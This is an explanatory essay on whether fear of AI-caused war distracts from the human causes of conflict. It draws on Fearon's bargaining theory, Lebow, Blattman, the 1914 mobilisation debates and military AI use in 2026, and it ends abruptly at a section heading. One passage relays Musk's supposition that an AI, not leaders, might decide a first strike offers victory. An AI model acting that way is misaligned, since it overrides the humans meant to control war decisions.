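# Does the fear of AI-caused war distract from the human causes of conflict?

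## What is the dispute about, and what part does AI play in war today?

In military use, artificial intelligence (AI) loosely means software that does work people would otherwise do by looking, remembering and judging, such as picking out a tank in a satellite photograph, summarising a thousand intelligence reports, or steering a drone after its radio link fails. Many armed forces now use some AI. The United States used it in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, Israel has used it in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine use it at the front. Its use has brought a fear, familiar from decades of films, that machines might one day start a war nobody wanted.

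Some writers think the fear of AI-caused war is misplaced, because people start wars and AI is one more tool they use. Others answer that a tool that acts by itself, faster than anyone can follow, changes what can happen in a crisis even if nobody's motives change. The dispute is hard to settle because the first group tends to make three claims at once.

### Three claims

The causal claim is that human motives and decisions cause wars. This is a claim about history and how states behave, so testing it means looking at how actual wars began.

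The distraction claim is that fear of AI-caused war reduces the attention or resources given to the human causes of war. Evidence on this would come from research budgets, news coverage and diplomats' schedules. The distraction claim could be false even if the causal claim is true, since newspapers can run sensational stories about robots without taking any time away from mediators' work.

The policy claim is that governments, funders and researchers should keep their focus on leaders' decisions and rivalries, and on the institutions that restrain leaders. Whether this is good advice depends on what works, and a rule about a machine is sometimes the easiest way to change what people do.

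A retired arms negotiator, for example, could consistently accept the causal claim and reject the distraction and policy claims. She might believe that a government's decision lay behind every war she has studied, but see no sign that her former colleagues neglect border disputes because the public worries about killer robots. She might also want a treaty limiting automated weapons, because she thinks inspectors can check weapons more easily than a government's ambitions. Proof that people cause wars would not change her mind about the other two claims.

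### Who holds what

On the human-causes view, wars come from human motives and decisions, and technology is a tool for carrying them out. The fullest recent statement of this view is a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). It argues that no government is likely to hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine, that researchers and policymakers have fixated on that scenario and neglected likelier dangers, and that grants and policy should focus on those dangers. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly*, calls AI a tool that helps people do what they want more efficiently, and he expects leaders to decide on war and peace "the same way they always have".

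Petti also quotes Lucy Suchman, a retired professor of anthropology, who says the image of the Terminator hides how armies and police forces already use data to choose targets. Her complaint resembles the distraction claim, but she thinks the fear of future machines draws attention away from present ones. The AI Frontiers commentator worries instead about arms races and leaders who miscalculate.

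The escalation view is that autonomy and speed in military AI add a risk of war or escalation that motives alone do not explain. Escalation means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Suppose two neighbouring countries are skirmishing along a border. If one bombs an airfield to frighten the other into backing down, the escalation is deliberate. If it bombs a radar station to protect its own aircraft, unaware that the other side relies on that radar to warn of nuclear attack, the escalation is inadvertent, because the government meant the act but did not foresee its effect. If a crew launches a missile by mistake during maintenance, the escalation is accidental, because nobody meant to launch it.

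Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is the best-known proponent of the escalation view. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), a summary from CNAS, the think tank where he works, he compared the battlefield with the stock market, where trading programs reacting to one another have sent prices tumbling within minutes. Regulators can halt trading in a stock, but there is no equivalent way to halt a battle. He calls the military equivalent of such a crash a flash war, a hypothetical rapid escalation produced by automated forces reacting to one another. For example, two drone fleets might be patrolling the same strait, one programmed to answer jamming with gunfire and the other to answer gunfire with a strike on the nearest base. The base could be burning before either admiral had read the first alert. Scharre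 told the 80,000 Hours podcast that competition could push armed forces towards this kind of speed even if they were uncomfortable with it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons share the worry. The coalition Stop Killer Robots warns in *Military and killer robots* that very fast systems could make conflicts "spiral rapidly out of control", and that sending machines in place of troops makes it easier to start a war. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), Anna Hehir wrote of "unintended escalation and accidental conflict". Her position is close to that of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for rules on AI.

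Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, voiced an early public form of the fear in September 2017. He wrote that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3", as Gajanan (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III*. Musk was blaming rivalry between states, a human cause, though people who cite the remark as a warning about rogue machines tend to miss this. He added that war might begin when an AI, rather than a country's leaders, decided that striking first offered the best path to victory.

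The two camps agree on more than their headlines suggest. The AI Frontiers commentator says that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, because of arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Edward Geist, a nuclear-security specialist at the research institute RAND, made a similar point in an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2018). He argued that leaders who think they will lose if they hesitate may get "itchier trigger fingers", in which case AI would make war more likely even with people nominally in control. On the other side, the campaigners at Stop Killer Robots write in *Problems with autonomous weapons* that people design and create technologies and have a responsibility to set limits on them. Hardly anyone in this argument denies that governments build the weapons and pursue the rivalries. The two sides disagree about what AI adds to the risk beyond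 human motives, and whether it adds enough to deserve separate research and rules.

### War as an instrument of policy

An early form of the human-causes view appears in *On War*, where Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, argued that war is a political instrument. In the older English translation quoted in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Carl von Clausewitz Archive*, he calls war a continuation of political dealings "by other means", with the political view as the object and war as the means. A government that wants a port can offer money for it, threaten its owner or send troops, and on this account all three are means to the same political end. If he is right, a drone is a tool for fighting a war that is itself a tool of policy, and an inquiry into the war's causes has to ask what the government wanted as well as how the drone was used.

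Later scholars of war have made the idea more precise. Suppose two countries claim the same oilfield. Both would lose lives and money by fighting, so there is usually some division of the oil that both prefer to war. The set of all such divisions is the bargaining range. The two countries may still fail to agree. If one is growing quickly, its neighbour may fear that it will break the deal in ten years, when no promise made today will bind it. This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. The neighbour may then choose preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive war, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike, as when a general sees tanks massing at the frontier in the evening and orders his own attack before dawn. Musk's imagined AI would be starting a pre-emptive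 war.

Military writers often distinguish the nature of war from its character. Its nature is what all wars share, such as violence, uncertainty and political purpose, while its character is how people fight in a given age, with pikes, muskets or drones. When a research programme at the New America Foundation wrote that technology was changing "the nature of warfare", Mewett (2014) gave the standard reply in *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character*, which is that tools and methods change but war's nature does not. Applied to AI, this reply is comforting because it implies that software would change the character of war but not its human core.

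Clausewitz gives that reply little support, although people often cite him for it. According to War Room, the US Army War College's podcast site, the distinction is often credited to him but is probably not that old. Echevarria (2017), in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, shows that Clausewitz wrote in 1812 and again in 1813 that the nature of war had changed, and that *On War* describes that nature as composite and variable. Clausewitz attributed the change to the French Revolution, which filled armies with citizens who cared about the outcome and let Napoleon aim at conquest where earlier kings had bargained. His writing therefore doesn't support the claim that war's nature can never change, but the change he described came from politics and popular feeling, not from a new weapon.

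Echevarria's reading also shows where AI would challenge the theory. Clausewitz saw hostility, chance and purpose at work in every war, so he never thought that purpose explained everything. But he did conclude that war has no logic of its own that drives it to extremes. On Echevarria's account, fighting grows or subsides because of policy. Scharre's flash war would be a counterexample, because the fighting would grow while policymakers were still finding out that it had begun. Whether a flash war can happen depends on how machines and armies behave, so it can't be settled by defining war's nature.

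### Where AI enters war in 2026

AI enters war at three main points, and the case for the escalation view differs a good deal between them.

The most widespread of these is the decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. A simple one might mark the buildings on a map that look like ammunition stores and leave an officer to choose which to bomb. In the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir and linked to Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to the AI Frontiers commentator. Senior officials, who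 chose the system themselves, credit AI for much of that pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Arab News reported in September. The US government has not disclosed whether AI played any part in the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab.

Cooper's assurance describes a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force. How much this protects anyone depends on what the person does before approving. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to miss what it does not flag. An analyst with this bias might approve every marked building and never look hard at the unmarked ones. Human Rights Watch is concerned that an officer relying on such output applies the law to information he cannot check.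 Hehir writes that operators in Gaza spent only seconds verifying and approving a strike. Approval given that quickly may be little more than a formality.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without separate approval or any other human action. The clearest example is a warship's missile defence, which has an automatic mode that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down once the crew switches it on. According to Scharre, such defences have existed since at least the 1980s, but crews have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. Newer weapons search for their targets. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch listed Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy among autonomous weapons with AI built into critical functions. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it.

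It is much less clear how often such weapons have killed without a person choosing the target. When Petti wrote, experts doubted manufacturers' claims of autonomous strikes, and one analysis suggested that Russia had turned off the AI functions on a version of the Lancet. That a weapon can choose a target is therefore weak evidence that its owner lets it do so. US policy does not forbid the practice. American officers like to say that humans will stay in the loop, but Scharre points out that this is not official policy. The relevant Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for a weapon that nobody supervises from moment to moment.

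Militaries have also long automated parts of the systems around nuclear command, which include the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the links that carry orders, and the procedures that connect them. Scharre says that nuclear operations already use automation in many places. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) separates rules-based systems, which follow fixed instructions and give the same answer each time, from neural networks, which find patterns in data in ways that are hard to trace. The difference matters because an engineer can read through the rules of an old warning system and find the faulty one, but a neural network may have no single faulty rule to find.

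Governments have, at least on paper, ruled out letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch, and section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. The AI Frontiers commentator also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Published requests are an imperfect guide, since an army is unlikely to publish requests for its most secret nuclear projects, but they are consistent with other public information. The commentator expects the danger to come from outside the launch decision, for example from manoeuvring missiles with AI-assisted guidance, which could cut the time a leader has to judge a warning from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. A similar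 essay, RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, argues that the main effect will be on how leaders think about escalation and risk when a machine has helped with the analysis.

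## Why do people and governments go to war?

The best-known explanations of war are mainly about leaders, governments and rivalries, with weapons as a secondary factor. This is good evidence for the view that war has human causes. But these explanations also include pressures on leaders that have little to do with what anyone wants.

### Waltz's three levels

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, sorted the causes of war into three levels in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). At the level of individuals, war comes from human nature or from particular leaders, as when a king invades his neighbour for glory. At the level of states, it comes from how a country is run. A junta might seize an island to distract its citizens from high food prices, for example. The third level is the international system, which political scientists call anarchic because no government above the states can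 enforce promises or punish attacks. In such a system, two cautious governments may each buy missiles for fear of the other and end up in a war that neither wanted.

In a sense, people always start wars, because people make the decisions at all three levels. But that does little to explain why the two cautious governments fought, since both only wanted to be safe. The AI Frontiers commentator also relies on the third level when he blames arms races. A defender of the human-causes view therefore has to count leaders' circumstances among the human causes, and she then agrees with people who worry about AI that motives alone don't explain the whole risk.

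Waltz wrote that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it". The lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but both sides lose lives and money in a war, whoever wins. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995), another political scientist, argued that Waltz had left out the main puzzle, which is why two governments that both know the harm war will do them don't agree on a settlement beforehand.

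### War as a failed bargain

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cause losses of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, in the same units.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and bear costs of 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A on average, and A does better with any settlement that gives it more than half the territory. B would win with probability 0.4 and bear costs of 0.15, so war is worth 0.25 to B, and B does better with any settlement that leaves it more than a quarter. Both sides are therefore better off with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the territory, which is called the bargaining range, than with war.

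The same steps work for other numbers. If A wins with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, the bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the combined cost of the war, a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal, and there is some room whenever fighting costs anything.

To get this result, Fearon has to assume that the two sides can divide the stake, that there is some true probability that A would win, and that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. He thinks few leaders have been such gamblers, with Hitler as a possible exception.

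Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.9, while B still puts it at 0.6. A expects 0.8 from a war, so it will demand at least that much, but B will concede at most 0.75. They can't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one. If A had made a smaller mistake and put its chance at 0.8, it would have settled for anything above 0.7, and the two could still have agreed. With these costs, the range of possible deals disappears once A's estimate is more than 0.25 above B's.

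### Why governments miss the deal

Overconfidence is a familiar explanation of war, but Fearon thought it needed explaining itself, because two rational governments with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate of their chances in a war. When rational governments still fail to settle, he argued, the reason must be private information, a commitment problem or an indivisible stake.

Private information is what a government knows about its own forces or willingness to fight that its rival does not. Both sides could gain by sharing it, but each has a reason to bluff because it wants a good deal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan's estimate was better because its spies had studied Russian forces in the region and its leaders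 knew how far their own army had improved. Japan could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win would have helped them prepare.

Governments that agree about their relative strength can still misjudge each other's resolve. If A puts the harm war would do to B at 0.3 when the true figure is 0.15, A might demand 0.85 of the territory, expecting B to give in, and B will fight. B could say beforehand that it would fight, but it would say the same if it were bluffing. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings as "some blustering". A government can make itself more believable by doing something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but mobilising is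 convincing partly because it makes war more likely.

A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. If striking first raises A's chance of winning to 0.75, and being struck first lowers it to 0.45, A now needs at least 0.65 of the territory to prefer peace to a surprise attack. By the same calculation, B will leave A at most 0.6. Both would still prefer some peaceful splits to an open war, but under any split, at least one of them would gain from a surprise attack.

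Fearon doubts that this extreme case of pre-emptive war has happened often. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range, so that an otherwise harmless bluff or misjudgement leads to war. He considers preventive war the more common result of a commitment problem.

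Territory can raise the same difficulty. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Losing the islands would have harmed Finland much less than a war, but the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, so they refused. The Soviet Union then invaded.

A stake is indivisible when the two sides cannot split it, like the Spanish throne, which two dynasties disputed before the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon found this the weakest of his explanations, since governments can usually add money or concessions on another matter, or take turns. Powell (2006) argued that apparent indivisibility is really a commitment problem, not a separate explanation. Two claimants could toss a coin for a crown, but the loser might then send his army anyway.

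The main criticism of Fearon's account is that it explains too little about any particular war. Governments always have secrets, and there is never a world government, yet most disputes end peacefully. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute turns violent is therefore partly a matter of chance. Fearon had conceded part of this, saying that his mechanisms hold all the time and that scholars must look to particulars, such as how fast power is shifting, to explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. If chance does decide some cases, even a complete list of the human causes would not be enough to predict which crises will lead to war.

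### What the leaders wanted

Fearon's model doesn't explain why a government values what it is fighting over. Richard Ned Lebow, a scholar of international relations, looked for an explanation in the historical record for his book *Why Nations Fight* (2010). He presented the data in an article the same year, *The Past and Future of War*.

He began with wars between states from 1648 to 2008 that killed at least 1,000 people, and kept those in which at least one side was a great power, a dominant power or a rising power. That left 94 wars out of roughly 150. For each war he used histories, and sometimes original documents, to decide who had started it and why. He allowed a war to have more than one motive, and counted 107 in all.

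| Motive | Times coded | Share of all motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, a state's rank among other states | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

The 58% is standing's share of the motives, and standing played a part in about two-thirds of the wars, sometimes alongside another motive. Lebow says that he favoured rival explanations where he could. He counted any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a war for security, and he gave security and standing equal weight as causes of the First World War, although he thought standing mattered more. "Other" includes Hitler's wars of aggression and a few cases in which subordinates drew unwilling leaders into fighting, such as a Japanese attack at Changkufeng in 1938.

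Lebow's data also show that leaders often failed to foresee the war they were starting. He identifies nine wars that drew in most of the great powers of their day, and attributes about 90% of the casualties in great-power wars to them. In six of the nine, the initiator had expected a short, isolated war against a weaker opponent, but other powers joined in. Austria meant to fight Serbia in 1914 and was soon at war with Russia, France and Britain. Computers played no part in this inadvertent escalation, which supports the claim that people are dangerous enough on their own. But these cases also show that the motive for starting a war may explain little about its eventual size.

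Lebow takes his findings as evidence against theories like Fearon's. Those who started wars lost 45 and won 46, a poor record if they were calculating their chances. He thinks they often had good information and ignored it, because leaders seeking honour or angry at a slight give little thought to risk.

The two accounts are easier to combine than he suggests. In Fearon's model, the costs of war are relative to the value of the prize, so the same number of deaths counts as a smaller cost to a leader who cares more about national standing. If the costs in the example fell from 0.1 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.03, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.25 to 0.05, and a little overconfidence would be enough to cause a war. Leaders who ignore warnings are harder for a theory of rational choice to explain, as Fearon partly admits. He knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent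 had concluded that their own chances of victory must be worse than they thought. He suggested that limits on people's reasoning might matter more than secret information about armies.

Lebow's figures depend on his own reading of past rulers' motives, and historians still disagree about many of those rulers. A more basic problem is that he studied only wars. Governments also seek standing in peacetime, through space programmes and national airlines. His data can show that the motive is common among states that attack, but not that it makes an attack more likely. Showing that would require a comparison with disputes that ended peacefully. Lebow acknowledges that he left out wars that never happened. He also says that security may look unimportant partly because he studied the states that attacked, and the states they attacked were certainly concerned about it.

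### Blattman's five causes

Christopher Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago's school of public policy, starts from the disputes that did not become wars. His essay *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* (Blattman, 2022), written for the Modern War Institute and drawn from his book *Why We Fight*, compares most writing about war to the work of a doctor who sees only the dying and forgets that most people are healthy. Foolish leaders, old hatreds and piles of weapons are present in disputes that end peacefully as well as in wars, so historians who look only at wars are too quick to conclude that these were the causes. European leaders managed one crisis after another in the fifteen years before 1914, including a standoff between Britain and France in Sudan and Austria's seizure of Bosnia, without starting a general war.

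Like Fearon, he treats war as a breakdown in bargaining, and he thinks it happens when leaders ignore the losses it will bring or are willing to accept them. He identifies five ways this can happen and sees signs of each in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

| Cause | How it leads to war | In the invasion of Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked interests | Leaders ignore costs that fall on other people | Putin does not have to weigh the interests of his soldiers and citizens |
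| Intangible incentives | Glory, faith or freedom seems worth the cost | Putin wanted a glorious legacy, and Ukrainians would not give up their sovereignty |
| Misperceptions | Leaders are overconfident, or subordinates hide bad news | Putin and his advisers badly underestimated how hard the war would be |
| Uncertainty | Neither side knows the other's strength or resolve | Few people knew how well Ukraine would fight or how united the West would be |
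| Commitment problems | One side cannot promise to hold back once it is stronger | Ukraine was acquiring drones and missiles and moving closer to Europe |

Blattman thinks the commitment problem may help explain only the timing of Russia's invasion. He considers the root cause to be Putin's concentration of power in himself over twenty years, because a ruler nobody can check is more prone to all five causes of war. Fearon deliberately treated each state as a single actor. The first row of the table adds that the costs and benefits of a war fall unevenly on the people within a country, a point that Hegre, a peace researcher who reviewed Blattman's book favourably, credits him with stressing.

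Critics can fairly say that this is a list of causes and not yet a theory of when they lead to war. Christopher Coyne, an economist who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, notes that Blattman presents the five as a typology. Coyne likens Blattman to an earlier economist, Kenneth Boulding, because both recognised that several causes act together to produce war. But Boulding rejected the search for universal causes. He compared peace to a bridge, which may collapse because the load is too heavy or the structure too weak, so he wanted to know about both. Blattman's argument about hatred and weapons also applies to his own list, since unchecked rulers and biased advisers are common in peacetime too. *Data and Five Reasons for War* treats each cause as a way that a condition for peaceful bargaining can fail. This helps someone investigating a war that has already begun, but it does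 not show how much uncertainty or vanity a dispute can involve without leading to war.

### Beliefs, information and time

Blattman's point about armaments is good evidence that a large stock of weapons does not cause war by itself, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of changing what weapons can do. None of these scholars treats technology as an explanation for war that competes with human decisions, but technology can change several of the factors they say lead people to choose war.

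AI can change what leaders believe about their chances of winning a war. Fearon mentions that analysts in different countries may disagree about how a technology will affect a battle, simply because the world is complicated. A general with a new AI targeting system might put his chance of victory at 0.9 while his opponent puts it at 0.6, and neither would have a previous war to check his estimate against.

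Technology also affects what each side can find out about the other. Satellite photographs of a tank division don't show how good the software directing the tanks is. A government with better software would face the same difficulty as Japan in 1904, because a demonstration good enough to convince a rival might also teach the rival how to counter it. But AI that helped analysts spot troop movements or count missiles would leave governments with fewer secrets, which, on Fearon's account, should make some wars less likely.

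Time is the hardest of the three to find in these theories, because they mostly assume there is enough of it. Russia and Japan exchanged proposals for months in 1903. In 1914 the British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then Austria and Germany had taken steps that made it harder to back down. Even several weeks were not enough time in that crisis. In Fearon's basic model, A makes a demand and B decides whether to accept it or fight, however long the decision takes. If automated forces were exchanging fire before B's leaders had heard of the demand, the model would no longer describe how the fighting began.

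## Has a weapon or a machine error ever started a war?

No known war has begun because a machine malfunctioned, and historians who have looked for accidental wars of any kind say they found none. Geoffrey Blainey, an Australian historian who studied three centuries of fighting for *The Causes of War*, concludes that "no wars are unintended or 'accidental'" (2025 edition, quoted in Lehmann, *The Paradoxes of War*). Blainey thinks leaders choose war but don't intend its length, its bloodshed or their own defeat. Evan Luard, a British politician and scholar, could find no war since 1400 that neither side intended when it broke out (*War in International Society*, 1986). The military historian Michael Howard wrote in 1984 that if history held any accidental wars, he had "yet to find them".

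These findings depend partly on what counts as an accident. Howard calls starting a war "almost by definition" a deliberate act. Suppose a faulty radar leads a border battery to shell a town, and the two armies exchange fire for two days before their governments agree to a ceasefire. Historians would probably call that a border incident. If one government instead used the shelling as its reason to invade, they would probably call it a deliberate war. They would count neither case as an accidental war, even though the invasion might never have happened without the faulty radar.

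Luard's test is also easy to pass, because it requires only that one side meant to fight. A government that attacked because its computers wrongly showed incoming missiles would still have intended the war. His work and Blainey's therefore give good reason to doubt that states drift into long wars without anyone deciding to fight, but less reason to doubt that an error could lead someone to make that decision.

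An attack of that kind would be a pre-emptive war, and those are rare. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter classed three of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as pre-emptive, or about 4%. They were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. No faulty machine led any of the attackers to believe that they were about to be attacked. Reiter argues that pre-emptive wars are rare because a government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and can lose allies abroad and support at home.

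Three cases are too few to say much about how pre-emptive wars begin, and one of them killed millions of people, so a low count does not mean a low risk. Reiter also counted only wars, which leaves out every crisis in which a government nearly struck first.

### Do weapons make war?

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the British and American governments, rejected the idea that weapons cause wars by tempting their owners to fight. He argued in *Weapons Don't Make War* (1993) that a weapon has no military meaning until a government gives it a purpose and a strategy. A tank can lead an invasion or block one, and nobody can tell which by inspecting it. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, had made the point more bluntly in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). "Men do not fight because they have arms", he wrote. He argued that they have arms because they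 think they need to fight, and that if disarmed they would use their fists or find new weapons.

Howard takes the same view of arms races. He compares them to the marriages European dynasties once arranged to keep up with their rivals' power, and he thinks the cause of war is fear of a rival's growing strength, whatever form that strength takes.

Morgenthau's remark is a good reason to expect that disarming two enemies will not make them friends, but it is less useful for comparing arsenals. Unlike a fist fight, an exchange of missiles may leave no time for anyone to step in. Two governments with the same quarrel could face different risks if they had a week to check a warning with one kind of weapon and ten minutes with another.

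### The railway timetables of 1914

Europe's armies in 1914 relied on railways, a technology that seemed to leave their governments very little time. To mobilise, a country called up its reservists and took them to the frontier. The National Archives explains that every unit had to leave at a set hour on a pre-arranged train, and that everyone assumed the first power to finish could strike first and perhaps win before the other side was ready. Germany depended most on speed. Its war plan called for sending most of the army to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its forces, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work.

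Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* starts from the British historian A. J. P. Taylor's conclusion that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* that heads of state tried to back away from war but that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". If Taylor and Tuchman were right, 1914 is a precedent for Scharre's flash war, though railway schedules rather than software drove the escalation.

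Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, blames the war on what people believed about weapons. Machine guns, barbed wire, repeating rifles and railways had all strengthened defenders, he argues, and wars in America, South Africa and Manchuria had shown this. European generals nevertheless convinced themselves that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove it with a calculation. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. With guns that fire ten times as fast, their lead grows to 10,000. Foch did not account for how much easier it is to hit a man crossing open ground than a man in a trench.

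Van Evera then explains how such a belief could lead to war. If attacking is easy, a small lead in troops wins a lot of territory, so a government gains by mobilising secretly, a few days before its rival. Secrecy makes diplomacy harder, because a government that hides its preparations may also hide its grievances and demands. Mobilising can then have the same effect as attacking, because it sets off the steps that end in war. On this account, the technology should have discouraged war in 1914, but people misunderstood it.

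In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate how far military schedules dictated events in 1914. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines the last week of July. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government agreed on secret measures to let it mobilise faster when the time came. It knew that Germany might respond if it found out, which it did. By 28 July the German chief of staff was complaining that his country's position was getting worse by the day.

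The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed that the Russians were bluffing. On 29 July he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. The British foreign secretary was also pressing for a deal, and by 31 July he was willing to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they refused a reasonable German offer. But Russia had ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and the news probably reached Berlin before the foreign secretary had drafted his message.

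Trachtenberg largely accepts the argument that general mobilisation cut the talks short, but he argues that there would have been no serious talks without the military measures. Bethmann changed course only because the Russian army had shown him that Russia might fight. As in Fearon's account of bluffing, the step that made the threat believable also made war more likely. Trachtenberg thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently, and he doesn't think the generals took control of events from the politicians.

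The two scholars who reply to him think the timetables explain even less. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If so, the war was preventive, and the order in which armies mobilised mattered little. Stephen Schuker, a historian, also holds Germany mainly responsible and says that only its leaders looked for an excuse to strike first. Trachtenberg sees similar thinking in France. On 6 August, with the war already under way, President Raymond Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer to mediate.

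Governments also gave up time when they had a political reason to. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, they considered looking like the defender more important than the military advantage of a sudden strike. Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that a stray clash could not make France look like the aggressor. Leaders who had lost control to a railway schedule could not have done this.

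*The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (Lieber, 2007) is the most direct challenge to Taylor and Van Evera. Keir Lieber, an American political scientist, uses newly available evidence about German planning to conclude that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, expected it to be long and bloody, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, the cult of the offensive does not explain Germany's decision, and Reiter's count of pre-emptive wars falls from three to two. Van Evera relies largely on what generals and politicians said and wrote about the virtues of attack, which they may have exaggerated to encourage their armies. But Lieber's conclusion is mainly about Germany, and Van Evera found some of the strongest enthusiasm for the offensive in France.

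Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, takes a position between these two. He describes Bethmann as taking a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the Balkans while accepting that it might become a continental one. The gamble failed partly because of Russia's general mobilisation. This account fits the evidence better than the claim that timetables imposed the war. Leaders in several capitals chose to risk war and knew that mobilising was dangerous, but mobilisation schedules gave them less time to change their minds. This gives some support to the escalation view, because the same leaders, with the same aims, might have reached a settlement with another week for diplomacy.

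### Technology beyond 1914

One war can't show whether technology generally makes war more likely, so political scientists have asked whether wars are more common when attackers have the advantage. Van Evera thought the historical data supported this idea so clearly that only very different data could overturn it. But in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon compared the idea with the record of wars between European states and found the support for it "decidedly mixed".

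Experts disagree about which inventions help attackers. One common rule is that mobility favours attack and firepower favours defence. By that rule, railways and tanks could count as offensive technologies, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Van Evera, however, lists railways among the inventions that helped defenders, and this disagreement lends some support to Gray's point about the tank. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber examines railways, artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and disputes the belief that some innovations favour attack and others defence. In a later book, *War and the Engineers*, he concludes that technology neither causes international conflict nor cures it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Professor publishes book on politics, technology, causes of war*.

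Caitlin Talmadge, a specialist in nuclear strategy, made a more precise version of the argument in "Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Using evidence from the Cold War, she argued that technology usually contributes to escalation by serving strategies that governments have already chosen. A navy that has decided to hunt an enemy's missile submarines, for example, will pay for better sonar. If the enemy then fears for its nuclear deterrent and escalates, the sonar was necessary, but the underlying cause was the decision to hunt submarines.

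Her argument covers much of military AI, since armed forces decide what to buy and how to use it. But it is about what usually happens, and about technology that does what its owners want. It doesn't cover a warning system that mistakenly reports an attack, because no one wants the system to do that.

### Two false alarms

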